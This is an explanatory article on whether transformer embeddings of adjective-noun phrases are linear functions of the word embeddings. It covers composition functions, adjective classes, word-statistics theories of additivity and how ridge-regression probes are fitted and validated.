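# Linear composition of adjective-noun meanings in transformer embeddings, and what ridge-regression probes show about it

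## Word vectors, phrase vectors and the question of linear composition

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, whether a single word or a paragraph. An embedding model is a network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so a search engine can use it to find the passages closest to a query by comparing their vectors. The model gives one vector to "red", another to "ball" and a third to "red ball". Linear composition is the hypothesis that the third vector can be calculated by multiplying the numbers in the first two by fixed weights and adding the results. Researchers often test this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

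Current embedding models are transformers, networks that pass a text through many layers of non-linear operations. Nothing in this design guarantees that the hypothesis holds. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the non-linearity makes it hard to predict how the vector of a two-word expression will relate to the vectors of its words.

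### From a text to one vector

Nearly all current embedding models follow the same general plan, according to *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Developers take a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, add a step that merges its output vectors into one, and train the combined model further on pairs of texts.

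EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google, is easy to follow because *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) gives all its dimensions. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers. Twenty-four layers then revise these vectors. In each layer, attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "ball" differs between "red ball" and "charity ball". After the last layer, the model averages the token vectors into one. A matrix expands this average to 3,072 numbers, and a second matrix reduces it to the final embedding of 768 numbers.

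Averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear operations. If the 24 layers processed each token in isolation, the embedding of "red ball" would be the sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball", apart from a change of scale and a constant. The constant would come from the short task label that the developers put in front of each text. Any serious departure from addition in a model of this kind must therefore come from the tokens affecting one another in the layers.

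The merging step is called pooling. Averaging, or mean pooling, is one way to do it, and *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19. The main alternative is last-token pooling, which keeps the final token's vector and discards the rest. It suits transformers built to generate text, because each token in those models draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last token draws on the whole text. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) adds that training to predict the next token encourages the final vector to encode everything so far. Which method works better depends on the model. Schechter Vera and colleagues tried four pooling methods, and mean pooling scored highest, with 53.6 across task types against 52.6 to 53.1 for the others. In *ReverseEOL* (2026), which takes embeddings from text generators without further training, last-token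 pooling beat two kinds of averaging, probably because the prompt asked the model to condense the text into one word. The argument from averaging does not apply to last-token pooling, because whatever "red" contributes to "red ball" has to reach the vector of "ball" through attention.

### Comparing vectors

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

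cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A high cosine between a predicted and an actual phrase embedding means little until one knows how high the prediction's cosine is with the wrong phrases. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, with "ball" at (1, 0), "red" at (0, 1) and "red ball" at (3, 4). The cosine between "red ball" and "ball" is 3/5, or 0.6, and between "red ball" and "red" it is 0.8. Adding the two word vectors gives (1, 1), whose cosine with "red ball" is 7/(5√2), or about 0.99. But if the model puts "green ball" at (4, 3), the sum of "red" and "ball" has the same cosine with that vector.

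Cosine similarity is also used in training. A text generator learns to predict the next token, and its internal vectors are a by-product of that task. To make an embedding model, developers usually add contrastive training. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model receives a text, a second text that belongs with it (such as the answer to a question) and a set of texts that do not. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the similarity of the matching pair relative to the others. EmbeddingGemma's training also penalizes similar embeddings for random pairs of texts, which spreads the vectors over the available space.

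Without training of this kind, a transformer may have no obvious vector for a whole text. The standard example is BERT, a widely used transformer from 2018. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) noted that BERT computes no independent sentence embedding. Researchers had either averaged its output vectors or used the vector at a special opening token, and nobody had checked whether either method gave useful sentence embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT further to produce them. A finding about "BERT embeddings" therefore depends on which vector the researchers used and which version of the network it came from.

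Methods such as word2vec, from 2013, store one fixed vector for each word, so "crane" has the same vector whether the sentence is about birds or building sites. In a transformer, the vector at "crane" changes with the sentence, so the word has no single vector to look up. Studies of composition mostly avoid this problem by running the model on the word alone. The "vector of red" is then the embedding of the word "red" on its own, and a test of linear composition compares separate runs on the adjective, the noun and the phrase. The test does not use the vector that the token "red" has inside the phrase.

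The models in these studies vary in size and age. Nagar and colleagues used commercial models from Google (768 numbers per embedding), Mistral (1,024) and OpenAI (3,072). Choi and Duerig (2026) announced a newer Google model in *Gemini Embedding 2* that places text, images, video and audio in one space.

### Compositionality

The idea that a phrase's meaning comes from its parts long predates these models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines the principle of compositionality as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Two observations support the principle. People understand phrases they have never met before, which philosophers call productivity. Also, anyone who understands "black dog" and "white cat" can understand "black cat" and "white dog", a pattern called systematicity.

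The principle of compositionality rules out very little by itself. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, recall a formal result that any semantics can be recast as compositional if the meanings may be abstract enough. Embeddings raise the same problem. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, call an embedding model compositional for a type of modifier if some function of the modifier's embedding and the noun's embedding always gives a result within a small distance ε of the phrase's embedding. Their proof shows that such a function exists trivially for any finite list of phrases, because a lookup table is enough. The claim has content only when one restricts the function and then tests it on phrases not used to choose it. Requiring the function to be linear is a severe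 restriction of this kind.

Linear composition is a restriction on vectors, while the principle of compositionality is about meanings. English could therefore be perfectly compositional even if a model's embeddings were not, as Mohr and colleagues stress.

Researchers usually study composition using adjective-noun phrases. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, call them a classic testbed because they are among the most frequent and transparent cases of one word modifying another. They are also easy to generate, since almost any common adjective can precede almost any common noun without changing the grammar, even if the result is implausible. Nagar and colleagues crossed 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to get 625 phrases, including "metal papaya" and "magenta watermelon". Because every word recurs in many combinations, one can leave out a particular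 pair and still fit on other phrases that contain each of its words.

### Kinds of adjective

Adjectives modify nouns in different ways. The standard classification treats a noun N as the set of things it applies to, and sorts adjectives by how the set for the whole phrase, AN, relates to the set for N. Partee (2007) sets out this classification in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* before criticising it.

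| Class | Example | Relation | What the phrase picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red ball | AN = A ∩ N | things that are red and are balls |
| Subsective | skilful surgeon | AN ⊆ N | surgeons who are skilled as surgeons |
| Privative | fake gun | AN ∩ N = ∅ | things that are not guns |
| Intensional | alleged thief | none | people who may or may not be thieves |

Intersective adjectives also satisfy the subsective condition, since a red ball is a ball. Partee separates the two classes with an inference test. If Francis is a skilful surgeon and a violinist, it does not follow that Francis is a skilful violinist, but a carnivorous mammal that is a pet is a carnivorous pet. Size words behave like "skilful", at least on the surface. Dhar and colleagues note that a small elephant is an animal but hardly a small animal. Partee calls the last class, which includes "alleged", plain nonsubsective,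 while Mohr and colleagues call it modal. Mohr and colleagues also add a fifth class, relational, for phrases such as "electric car", where the reader must supply the relation (powered by electricity).

This classification suggests that a linear rule should do well with intersective adjectives, because they add the same condition whatever the noun, which resembles adding the same vector each time. By contrast, what "skilful" requires depends on the noun, and "fake" cancels part of the noun's meaning but leaves some of it, such as the look of a gun. The comparison between conditions and vectors is only an analogy, because an embedding is not a set. A model trained on similarity may well put "fake gun" close to "gun" because the two appear in similar texts.

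The classes are also less firm than they look in the table. Partee argues that privative adjectives are really subsective ones that force the reader to widen the noun, since the question "Is that gun real or fake?" makes sense only if "gun" covers fake guns. In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch took sentences containing 60 privative and intensional adjectives, deleted the adjective, and asked people whether the shorter sentence followed from the original. For words like "alleged" it should have been impossible to tell, but the judges said it did follow in 80 per cent of cases. For privative adjectives the answer depended on the noun. Taking part in a mock debate counted as taking part in a debate, but a mock execution did not count as an execution. If embeddings reflect that difference, a rule in which "mock" makes the same contribution to every phrase will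 not capture it.

Even colour words can change meaning with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a brown maple leaf painted green. "This leaf is green" seems true when the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration and false when the speaker is trying to identify the tree. An embedding model that receives only the words "green leaf" has no information about the speaker's purpose, so it assigns the phrase the same vector in both cases.

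### Phrases and compounds

English also joins words into compounds, and several studies of linear composition rely on them. A compound is a conventional unit with a meaning of its own, often written as a single word. Some compounds are transparent, such as "bookstore", a store for books. In others, the parts are misleading or give little indication of the meaning. A hotdog is not a dog, and Nagar and colleagues explain that the dumbbell takes its name from a church bell that makes no sound. Dhar and colleagues use the pair "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", of which only the first is a coat.

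Spelling is a poor guide to the difference. "Flea market" is two words but no more transparent than many single-word compounds, and "Red Cross" has the form of an adjective-noun phrase but names an organisation. Even in transparent compounds, no word states how the parts are related, whereas the relation is plain in "red ball". For example, a chocolate ball is made of chocolate, while a bookstore sells books. Applying results on compounds to adjective-noun phrases therefore requires care, because compounds vary in transparency and in how their parts are related, and a familiar compound's vector may reflect its use as a unit more than its parts.

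### Three separate questions

To test whether a linear rule can predict phrase embeddings, one fits the rule on some phrases and measures its error in predicting the embeddings of others. This test doesn't require a view about what the embeddings represent, and its result applies to the particular model, phrases and error measure used.

Even an accurate prediction may fail to capture meaning, because the target embedding may itself represent meaning poorly. Mohr and colleagues tested whether a standard embedding model, before they trained it further, placed terms closer to their correct definitions than to negated versions of those definitions. It scored 0.470, where guessing gives 0.5, so it tended to favour the negated versions. A rule that predicted such a model's embeddings perfectly would reproduce the mistake. Evidence about meaning has to come from outside the embeddings, for instance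 from human judgements or the inferences a phrase allows.

The hardest question is whether the model computes phrases in the way the rule does. Nefdt and Potts distinguish three kinds of compositionality in human language. In process compositionality, people carry out the steps of a compositional analysis. In state compositionality, such an analysis fits the structure, with no claim that anyone carries it out. In outcome compositionality, only the inputs and outputs look compositional, as with "better late than never", which can be analysed word by word although speakers may have memorised it. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models reach process compositionality in some cases, and that this may explain their success with new expressions. By their own distinction, however, success with new expressions is evidence about outcomes, and so is a regression that predicts phrase embeddings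 from word embeddings.

A linear rule can closely predict the output of a nonlinear process. For example, if a device squares its input, the line 21x − 110 predicts its output to within 0.25 for inputs between 10 and 11, where the output runs from 100 to 121. This close fit does not reveal that the device is squaring. Phrase embeddings could be similar. The layers of a transformer may do something complicated whose results happen to lie close to a linear rule over the few hundred phrases in a test.

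Dhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal vectors of several text generators. The classifiers predicted better than chance whether a phrase such as "red car" entailed "red vehicle", though the same text generators often failed when asked such questions directly. A vector can contain information that the network doesn't use. Dhar and colleagues conclude that testing whether the network uses it requires interventions such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal vector with one from a different input and checks whether the output changes.

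## The linear models under test and what each can express

A composition function predicts a phrase's embedding from the embeddings of its two words. Here u is the adjective's embedding, v is the noun's, w(a, n) is the actual embedding of the phrase made from adjective a and noun n, and ŵ is the prediction. Each is a list of d numbers. The parameter counts below use d = 768, the size of EmbeddingGemma's output.

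*Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) provided a framework that later studies still use. It starts with an unrestricted function of the word vectors u and v, the grammatical relation between the words, and any background knowledge. Holding the relation fixed (here, adjective before noun) and leaving out background knowledge reduces this to a function of u and v. The function is additive if each number in the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in u and v, and multiplicative if each is a weighted sum of products of one number from u and one from v.

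### Additive functions

Vector addition, ŵ = u + v, has no learned parameters. Some researchers take the average instead, which points in the same direction and so gives the same cosine similarities. Addition ignores word order, so it makes the same prediction for "houseboat" and "boathouse". Weighted addition, ŵ = αu + βv, fixes this with two learned scalar weights, which let the noun count for more than the adjective or the reverse.

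The shared linear map is far more flexible:

ŵ = Au + Bv + b

A and B are 768 × 768 matrices and b is a constant vector. The map is "shared" because the same A applies to every adjective and the same B to every noun. Each number in the prediction can depend on all 1,536 numbers in the two word embeddings. For instance, A could remove whatever in the embedding of "red" reflects its being a one-word text and keep what reflects its being a colour. Nagar and colleagues fit this function when they use ridge regression to predict phrase embeddings from u and v joined end to end. The function has 2 × 768² + 768 = 1,180,416 parameters.

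A free additive model, ŵ = x + y, learns one vector x for each adjective and one vector y for each noun, fitted so that their sums match the phrase embeddings as well as possible. It doesn't use the embeddings of the separate words. With 25 adjectives and 25 nouns, it learns 50 vectors, or 38,400 numbers. It can predict the embedding of a new pairing of words in its training phrases, but it has no vector for a new word.

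Each of these functions includes the one before it as a special case. Vector addition is weighted addition with α = β = 1, and weighted addition is a shared linear map whose matrices only rescale their inputs. Every shared linear map is also a free additive model for the words in the test, with x = Au + b and y = Bv. The reverse usually holds for small vocabularies. If the 25 adjective embeddings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a matrix A can map them to any 25 vectors, and the same is true of B and the nouns. An unpenalised shared linear map can therefore fit exactly what the free additive model can on a 25-by-25 table, but it also makes predictions for words outside the table.

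### Functions in which the words interact

Baroni and Zamparelli proposed in 2010 that an adjective is better treated as an operation on nouns than as a vector. Their adjective-matrix model gives each adjective its own matrix M and predicts ŵ = Mv. Each matrix has 589,824 parameters, so 25 adjectives need about 14.7 million. If each adjective occurs with 24 nouns in the fitting data, those phrases provide only 18,432 numbers to determine its matrix. Infinitely many matrices then fit perfectly, and choosing one requires a penalty or some other restriction. If each adjective also gets its own constant vector, this model contains the shared linear map as the special case where every matrix is B and each constant is Au + b.

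Bride, Van de Cruys and Asher (2015), in *A Generalisation of Lexical Functions for Composition in Distributional Semantics*, pointed out that a rare adjective may occur often enough to learn a vector for it but not a matrix. "Evanescent", for example, occurs 359 times in a web corpus of about two billion words. They also objected that a separate matrix for each adjective treats modification as if it followed no general principles. They proposed a bilinear map, a single three-dimensional array of weights that turns any adjective's vector into a matrix, which then multiplies the noun's vector. Each number in the prediction is a weighted sum of all the products of an entry of u and an entry of v. At 768 dimensions the array has 768³ = 452,984,832 entries. Bride and colleagues used vectors reduced to 300 dimensions, which still requires 27 million entries.

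The elementwise product, ŵ = u ∘ v, keeps only the products of entries in the same position and has no parameters to fit. Mitchell and Lapata found it more appealing than addition on linguistic grounds, because addition "lumps their contents together" while multiplication lets one word select what is relevant in the other. They had in mind vectors of word counts, which are never negative. Transformer embeddings have both positive and negative entries, so two strongly negative entries give a large positive product, and the idea of selection no longer applies.

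Dilation has one learned number, λ:

ŵ = (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u

Dilation splits the noun's vector into a part along the adjective's direction and a remainder, and multiplies the first part by λ. For any given adjective, this is equivalent to multiplying the noun's vector by a matrix, which a fixed formula computes from the adjective's vector.

Nagar and colleagues also used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. With 1,536 inputs and 768 outputs, such a network requires 525,440 parameters, less than half as many as the shared linear map. Its non-linear units let it combine the words in ways a sum cannot. But it cannot express everything the shared linear map can, because its output passes through 128 units and so lies in a 128-dimensional slice of the 768-dimensional space. If ridge regression beats this network, the reason may be the narrow layer rather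 than a lack of interaction between the words.

| Function | Formula | Parameters at d = 768 | Allows interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | u + v | 0 | no |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv | 2 | no |
| Shared linear map | Au + Bv + b | 1,180,416 | no |
| Free additive model | x + y | 768 per word | no |
| Adjective matrix | Mv | 589,824 per adjective | yes |
| Elementwise product | u ∘ v | 0 | yes |
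| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 1 | yes |
| Bilinear map | weighted sums of all products | 452,984,832 | yes |
| Small neural network | two hidden layers | 525,440 | yes |

### The limit on every additive function

Take two adjectives, a and a′, and two nouns, n and n′. Under a shared linear map, the predictions for "a n" and "a n′" both contain Au + b, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

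ŵ(a, n) − ŵ(a, n′) = B(v − v′)

The adjective has dropped out of the right-hand side. The same subtraction with a′ therefore gives the same result, and

ŵ(a, n) − ŵ(a, n′) = ŵ(a′, n) − ŵ(a′, n′)

The four predictions form a parallelogram, because swapping "lion" for "statue" moves the prediction by the same vector whether the adjective is "old" or "stone". The interaction is the part of the real phrase embeddings that deviates from this pattern, and no sum of an adjective term and a noun term can reproduce it.

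The shared linear map cannot fit phrase embeddings that contain an interaction, even when it has more parameters than there are numbers to fit. At 768 dimensions, the embeddings of Nagar and colleagues' 625 adjective-noun phrases total 480,000 numbers, and the map has 1.18 million parameters. On a complete table, the free additive model's best fit for a phrase is the average embedding of all phrases with that adjective, plus the average for all phrases with that noun, minus the average for all phrases. The error of this fit is the interaction, and no shared linear map can have a smaller total squared error on that table.

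For example, suppose one direction in the embedding space encodes whether the thing described is alive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Phrase | Actual value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| old lion | 1 | 0.75 |
| old statue | 0 | 0.25 |
| stone lion | 0 | 0.25 |
| stone statue | 0 | −0.25 |

The actual values average 0.25, and their squared distances from that average sum to 0.75. The fit misses each value by 0.25, so its squared errors sum to 0.25. The share of variance explained, the usual measure of a regression's success, is therefore two thirds. But replacing "old" with "stone" should lower the value for a lion from 1 to 0 and leave the value for a statue at 0, whereas the fit lowers both by 0.5.

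In a real embedding, such a failure could be very easy to miss. If "alive" accounted for one per cent of the variance among phrase embeddings and everything else were additive, the best additive fit would still explain about 99.7 per cent of the variance. An additive fit can also preserve the right classification, since a cut-off at 0.5 separates the old lion from the other three phrases. For some other patterns, the best additive fit explains none of the variance. For example, a long holiday and a short delay are welcome, while a short holiday and a long delay are less so. If the first two phrases have a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0, the best additive fit is 0.5 for all four.

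An adjective's effect can depend on the noun without producing an interaction. Suppose "small" reduces a thing's usual height by 30 per cent. A small elephant is then 210 centimetres tall instead of 300, and a small mouse 2.1 instead of 3. The elephant's reduction is 100 times the mouse's in centimetres, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying any height by 0.7 subtracts the same amount from its logarithm. An embedding that encoded the logarithm of size could therefore represent "small" with a single vector, even though "small" is a subsective adjective.

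Taking logarithms would make even the lion example additive if its zeros were small positive numbers. If the four values were 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their base-10 logarithms would be 0, −2, −2 and −4, which are exactly additive. Whether a phrase composes linearly depends partly on the scale on which the vectors represent meaning. The main theory of why word vectors add also involves logarithms of word frequencies.

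### Additivity from word statistics

The Skip-Gram version of word2vec learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it. It models the log probability that a word c appears near "red" as the dot product of a vector for "red" and a vector for c, minus a constant. Adding the vectors of "red" and "ball" therefore multiplies their two probability distributions. Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, likened the product to a logical AND, since a word gets a high probability only if it is likely to appear near both. They argued that this is why the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" is close to the vector for "Volga River".

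Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, worked out when this argument is exact. They defined the composition of a set of words as the vector whose predicted neighbours best match the neighbours of the whole set. Besides the Skip-Gram formula, they assumed that once a nearby word c is known, the words in the set occur independently of each other. For an adjective and a noun this gives

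p(c | a, n) ∝ p(c | a) p(c | n) / p(c)

The sum of the two word vectors accounts for the product in the numerator but not the division by p(c), the overall frequency of c. If all words were equally common, p(c) would be constant and the sum would be exactly right. Otherwise, the correct composition is the solution to a system of non-linear equations. Gittens and colleagues acknowledged that equal frequencies are unrealistic, since a few words account for most of any text. They also noted that addition worked better in Mikolov and colleagues' experiments when the training data made word frequencies more even.

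Another line of work uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Word2vec's vectors approximately reproduce a table of these values. For any word c near a phrase, the definition of PMI gives an exact identity:

PMI(an, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(n, c) + log[p(a, n | c) / (p(a | c) p(n | c))] − log[p(a, n) / (p(a) p(n))]

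The last term is the same for every c, so it shifts every entry of the vector by the same amount. The third term contains the interesting departures from addition, and is large when, for example, "stone" and "lion" appear together near "museum" more often than their separate frequencies near it would suggest. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) uses error terms of this kind to explain analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen, and shows that word2vec's own vectors carry a further error that grows with the number of words added. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) disputes that explanation of analogies. The identity itself follows from algebra, so the open question is how large its error terms are in real text.

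In *The Mechanism of Additive Composition*, Tian, Okazaki and Inui (2015) proved an upper bound on the error from approximating a phrase's "natural" vector by the average of its two word vectors. The natural vector is built from the contexts in which the phrase itself occurs. The bound shrinks as the two words occur more exclusively together. For example, some of the contexts of "rate" are those where it stands next to "tax", and these are nearly the same as the contexts of "tax rate". Averaging the vectors of "tax" and "rate" reinforces the part they share, while the unshared parts tend to cancel if they are nearly independent. The proof assumes an unlimited corpus, a power law for the frequencies of words and of their co-occurrences, and vectors built with a function that rises steeply near zero and slowly afterwards, as a logarithm does.

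The bound is weak for "red ball" because each word mostly occurs without the other. Addition may still work there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. "Magenta watermelon" may be too rare to have a natural vector at all. In a corpus of 100 million words, Tian and colleagues counted about 16,000 words that occur more than 200 times. Those words could form 256 million two-word sequences, but only 46,000 sequences occur that often.

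In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) started from the meanings of words instead. Their model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. Co-occurrence probabilities are then products over attributes, and PMI values are sums. Vectors built from PMI become a constant plus a weighted sum of attributes, so analogies hold exactly however strong or weak each attribute is. With vectors built from the raw ratios, analogies hold this well only if the attributes have weak and similar effects and the vectors have few dimensions. The theory also explains why an analogy survives when every co-occurrence of the word pairs that exemplify it is removed from the corpus, which had puzzled earlier researchers.

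In this model, whether phrase vectors form a parallelogram depends on the phrases' attributes. The vectors for "old lion", "stone lion", "old statue" and "stone statue" would form one if changing "old" to "stone" changed the same attributes for lions as for statues. They would not if "alive" is one of the attributes, because "stone" changes it only for lions.

Attributes that vary continuously pose a different problem. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that the vectors for words such as months and years lie on curves if how often two of the words occur together depends only on the interval between them. Months form a loop, and years form a bent line. Their predictions matched the geometry they measured in large text embedding models and language models. On a circle of months, the step from January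 to April is the opposite of the step from July to October, so no single vector can represent "three months later", although a single rotation matrix can. A similar problem may arise with "small". Even if it shifts every noun by the same amount on a logarithmic scale of size, the corresponding vectors will differ if the model represents that scale as a curve.

Apart from such comparisons, these theories concern vectors derived directly from counts of neighbouring words. A transformer instead computes the embedding of "red ball" each time it processes the phrase, and its architecture gives separate reasons to expect sums.

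### Sums inside a transformer

In each layer of a transformer, a feed-forward step comes after attention. It is a small non-linear network that processes each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, through what engineers call a residual connection. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, used this to write the final vector of any token as a sum of four terms:

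e = i + h + f + c

Here i is the token's initial vector, which depends on the other words only through rescaling along the way. The terms h and f collect the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps, respectively, and c collects constants. On BERT, the sum of the four terms matched the actual output to within about 10⁻⁷.

This is a sum over parts of the network, whereas linear composition requires a sum over words. The two would coincide if the attention weights and the rescaling factors were fixed and the feed-forward steps were linear. A model with mean pooling would then compute a fixed linear function of its input vectors. But the attention weight from "ball" to "red" depends on both words, and the rescaling depends on everything computed so far. Mickus and colleagues also tested how close BERT's feed-forward steps are to linear by fitting a linear regression from each step's input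 to its output, using almost 900,000 tokens from European Parliament proceedings. The regression left between 30 and 60 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

They also measured how much each term contributes to the final vector, on a scale where the four contributions sum to 1. The initial vector contributed the most at first, but its contribution fell to 0.045 by the last layer. BERT therefore does not fit a simple account in which residual connections carry the vectors of "red" and "ball" to the output more or less intact. The constants contributed up to 0.23. These constants push all of a model's embeddings in a similar direction (anisotropy), which raises the cosine between any two of them.

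Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture still forces some linear structure. The steps that pass information between tokens, and the final step that scores possible next tokens, apply matrices to a vector. They show that if such a matrix can recover a feature from the vector in every context, the relevant information must always lie in the same subspace. Their theorem covers text generators with residual connections, parameters shared across positions and a linear output layer. To check that the linear reading matters, they trained a two-layer transformer with a non-linear output network on modular division. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear classifier on the same internal vectors reached only about 20 per cent. In some other runs, a regular circular structure emerged and the linear classifier succeeded.

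The theorem assumes that a linear reading works rather than proving it. It also does not imply additivity, because the direction for a feature may be constant while its strength varies with context, as Saurez and colleagues allow. For example, a model could have one fixed direction for "alive" and place the old lion at 1 and the other three phrases at 0 along it.

### Additivity as a condition for generalising

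In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) reach a stronger conclusion by asking what a model needs to handle combinations it has not seen. They consider inputs that vary in several concepts, such as colour and shape. A linear classifier for each concept, trained on some of the combinations, must recognise the concept in all of them.

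They require that every combination have a region of the space, that the classifiers be right on every combination, including the unseen ones, and that retraining on any other permitted set of combinations leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. The proof assumes that each concept has two values and that the embeddings stay fixed while the classifiers train by gradient descent on the standard cross-entropy loss. It also assumes that the permitted training sets take one of two forms: just over half of all combinations, or a starting combination plus, for each concept, one combination that differs from it only in that concept.

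Under these conditions every embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept value, as in the free additive model. The vector that changes one concept must also be at right angles to the vector that changes any other. Roughly, gradient descent of this kind settles on the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. For every permitted training set to give the same boundary, every point must lie exactly at the margin. Changing an object's shape then cannot move it nearer to or farther from the colour boundary, and changing its colour always moves it by the same vector.

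The result depends mainly on the requirement that probabilities stay unchanged, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Without it, a classifier can recognise "stone" in every combination even if "stone lion" sits some way off the parallelogram, as long as it stays on the correct side of the boundary. They also measured how close existing models come to this ideal, using image embeddings from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per concept value explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variance, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and models with higher scores were better at recognising concepts in unseen combinations. These scores cover only the part of each embedding that the concept classifiers use, so interactions outside that part do not lower them.

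For phrases, the closest equivalent of these concepts is the identity of the two words. If a model's embeddings met all the conditions, a linear classifier could recognise "stone" and "lion" in any pairing. The theorem does not require the embedding to record facts about the combination, such as whether a stone lion is alive.

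## How a ridge-regression probe is fitted and checked

A study of composition may have only a few hundred phrases to estimate the 1.18 million parameters of a shared linear map. Infinitely many maps then fit those phrases equally well, so ridge regression adds a penalty that makes the solution unique. The fitted map is a probe, a simple model used to test what can be predicted from a network's vectors. The calculation is short, and most of the work is ruling out several other explanations for a high score that have little to do with composition.

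### The ridge estimate

For each phrase, join the adjective's embedding u and the noun's embedding v end to end to make a row of 1,536 numbers. The rows for all n phrases form a matrix Z, and the phrases' own embeddings form a matrix Y with n rows and 768 columns. After subtracting each column's mean, ridge regression finds the matrix C that minimises

‖Y − ZC‖² + k‖C‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and k is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the total squared error over the phrases, and the second grows with the size of the weights. The minimum has an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

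C = (ZᵀZ + kI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

The transpose of the top half of C is the matrix A of the shared linear map, and the transpose of the bottom half is B. The constant b restores the means.

Without the penalty (k = 0) this is ordinary least squares, which requires ZᵀZ to have an inverse. ZᵀZ has no inverse if there is any direction in which the inputs don't vary. The rows for the 625 phrases in a 25-by-25 grid contain only 25 different adjective embeddings and 25 noun embeddings. After the means are subtracted, the rows vary in at most 48 of the 1,536 possible directions, so least squares leaves the weights in the other 1,488 undetermined. Adding kI makes the inverse exist and sets those weights to zero.

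In the directions where the inputs do vary, the penalty shrinks the weights. If the squared inputs along a principal direction sum to s², ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight there by s²/(s² + k). With k = 1, the weight is multiplied by 0.9 when s² = 9 and by 0.1 when s² = 1/9. The penalty therefore acts mainly on directions in which the words barely differ, where least squares is most likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

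The same penalty k can be weak for one embedding model and strong for another. In the 25-by-25 grid, if the embeddings have length 1 and every two adjectives have cosine c, then s² is 25(1 − c) for each adjective direction. A penalty of 1 then shrinks the adjectives' effects by 5 per cent if c is 0.2 and by 21 per cent if c is 0.85. Nagar and colleagues set the penalty to 1 for all their models and report that regression without a penalty gave very similar results, so the choice probably mattered little for their data.

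### Choosing the penalty

Probe scores can depend on choices unrelated to the network under study. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list several, including regularisation (the penalty), the optimiser, early stopping and the split between training and test data. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so it needs no optimiser or early stopping, but its scores can still depend on the penalty and the split.

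Researchers usually choose the penalty by cross-validation. They list candidate values, often powers of ten, and divide the fitting phrases into perhaps ten parts. For each candidate, they fit the probe on nine parts, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. They then keep the value with the smallest average error. That error is slightly too low as an estimate, because it is the lowest of several, so the final score should come from phrases that were not used to choose the penalty.

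Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, kept these roles separate when they predicted the vectors of 823,000 phrases from the vectors of their two parts. In each of ten rounds they fitted on 90 per cent of the phrases, used 5 per cent to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the last 5 per cent. Their best probe was weighted addition plus a constant, which is much smaller than a shared linear map.

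Scoring a large probe on the data used to fit it would be a serious mistake, because it can fit noise. Even if the target values were pure noise, least squares with 1,536 inputs fitted to 3,000 phrases would explain about half of their variance on those phrases. Nagar and colleagues describe an 80–20 split between training and test data for their neural network, but they don't describe a split for ridge regression.

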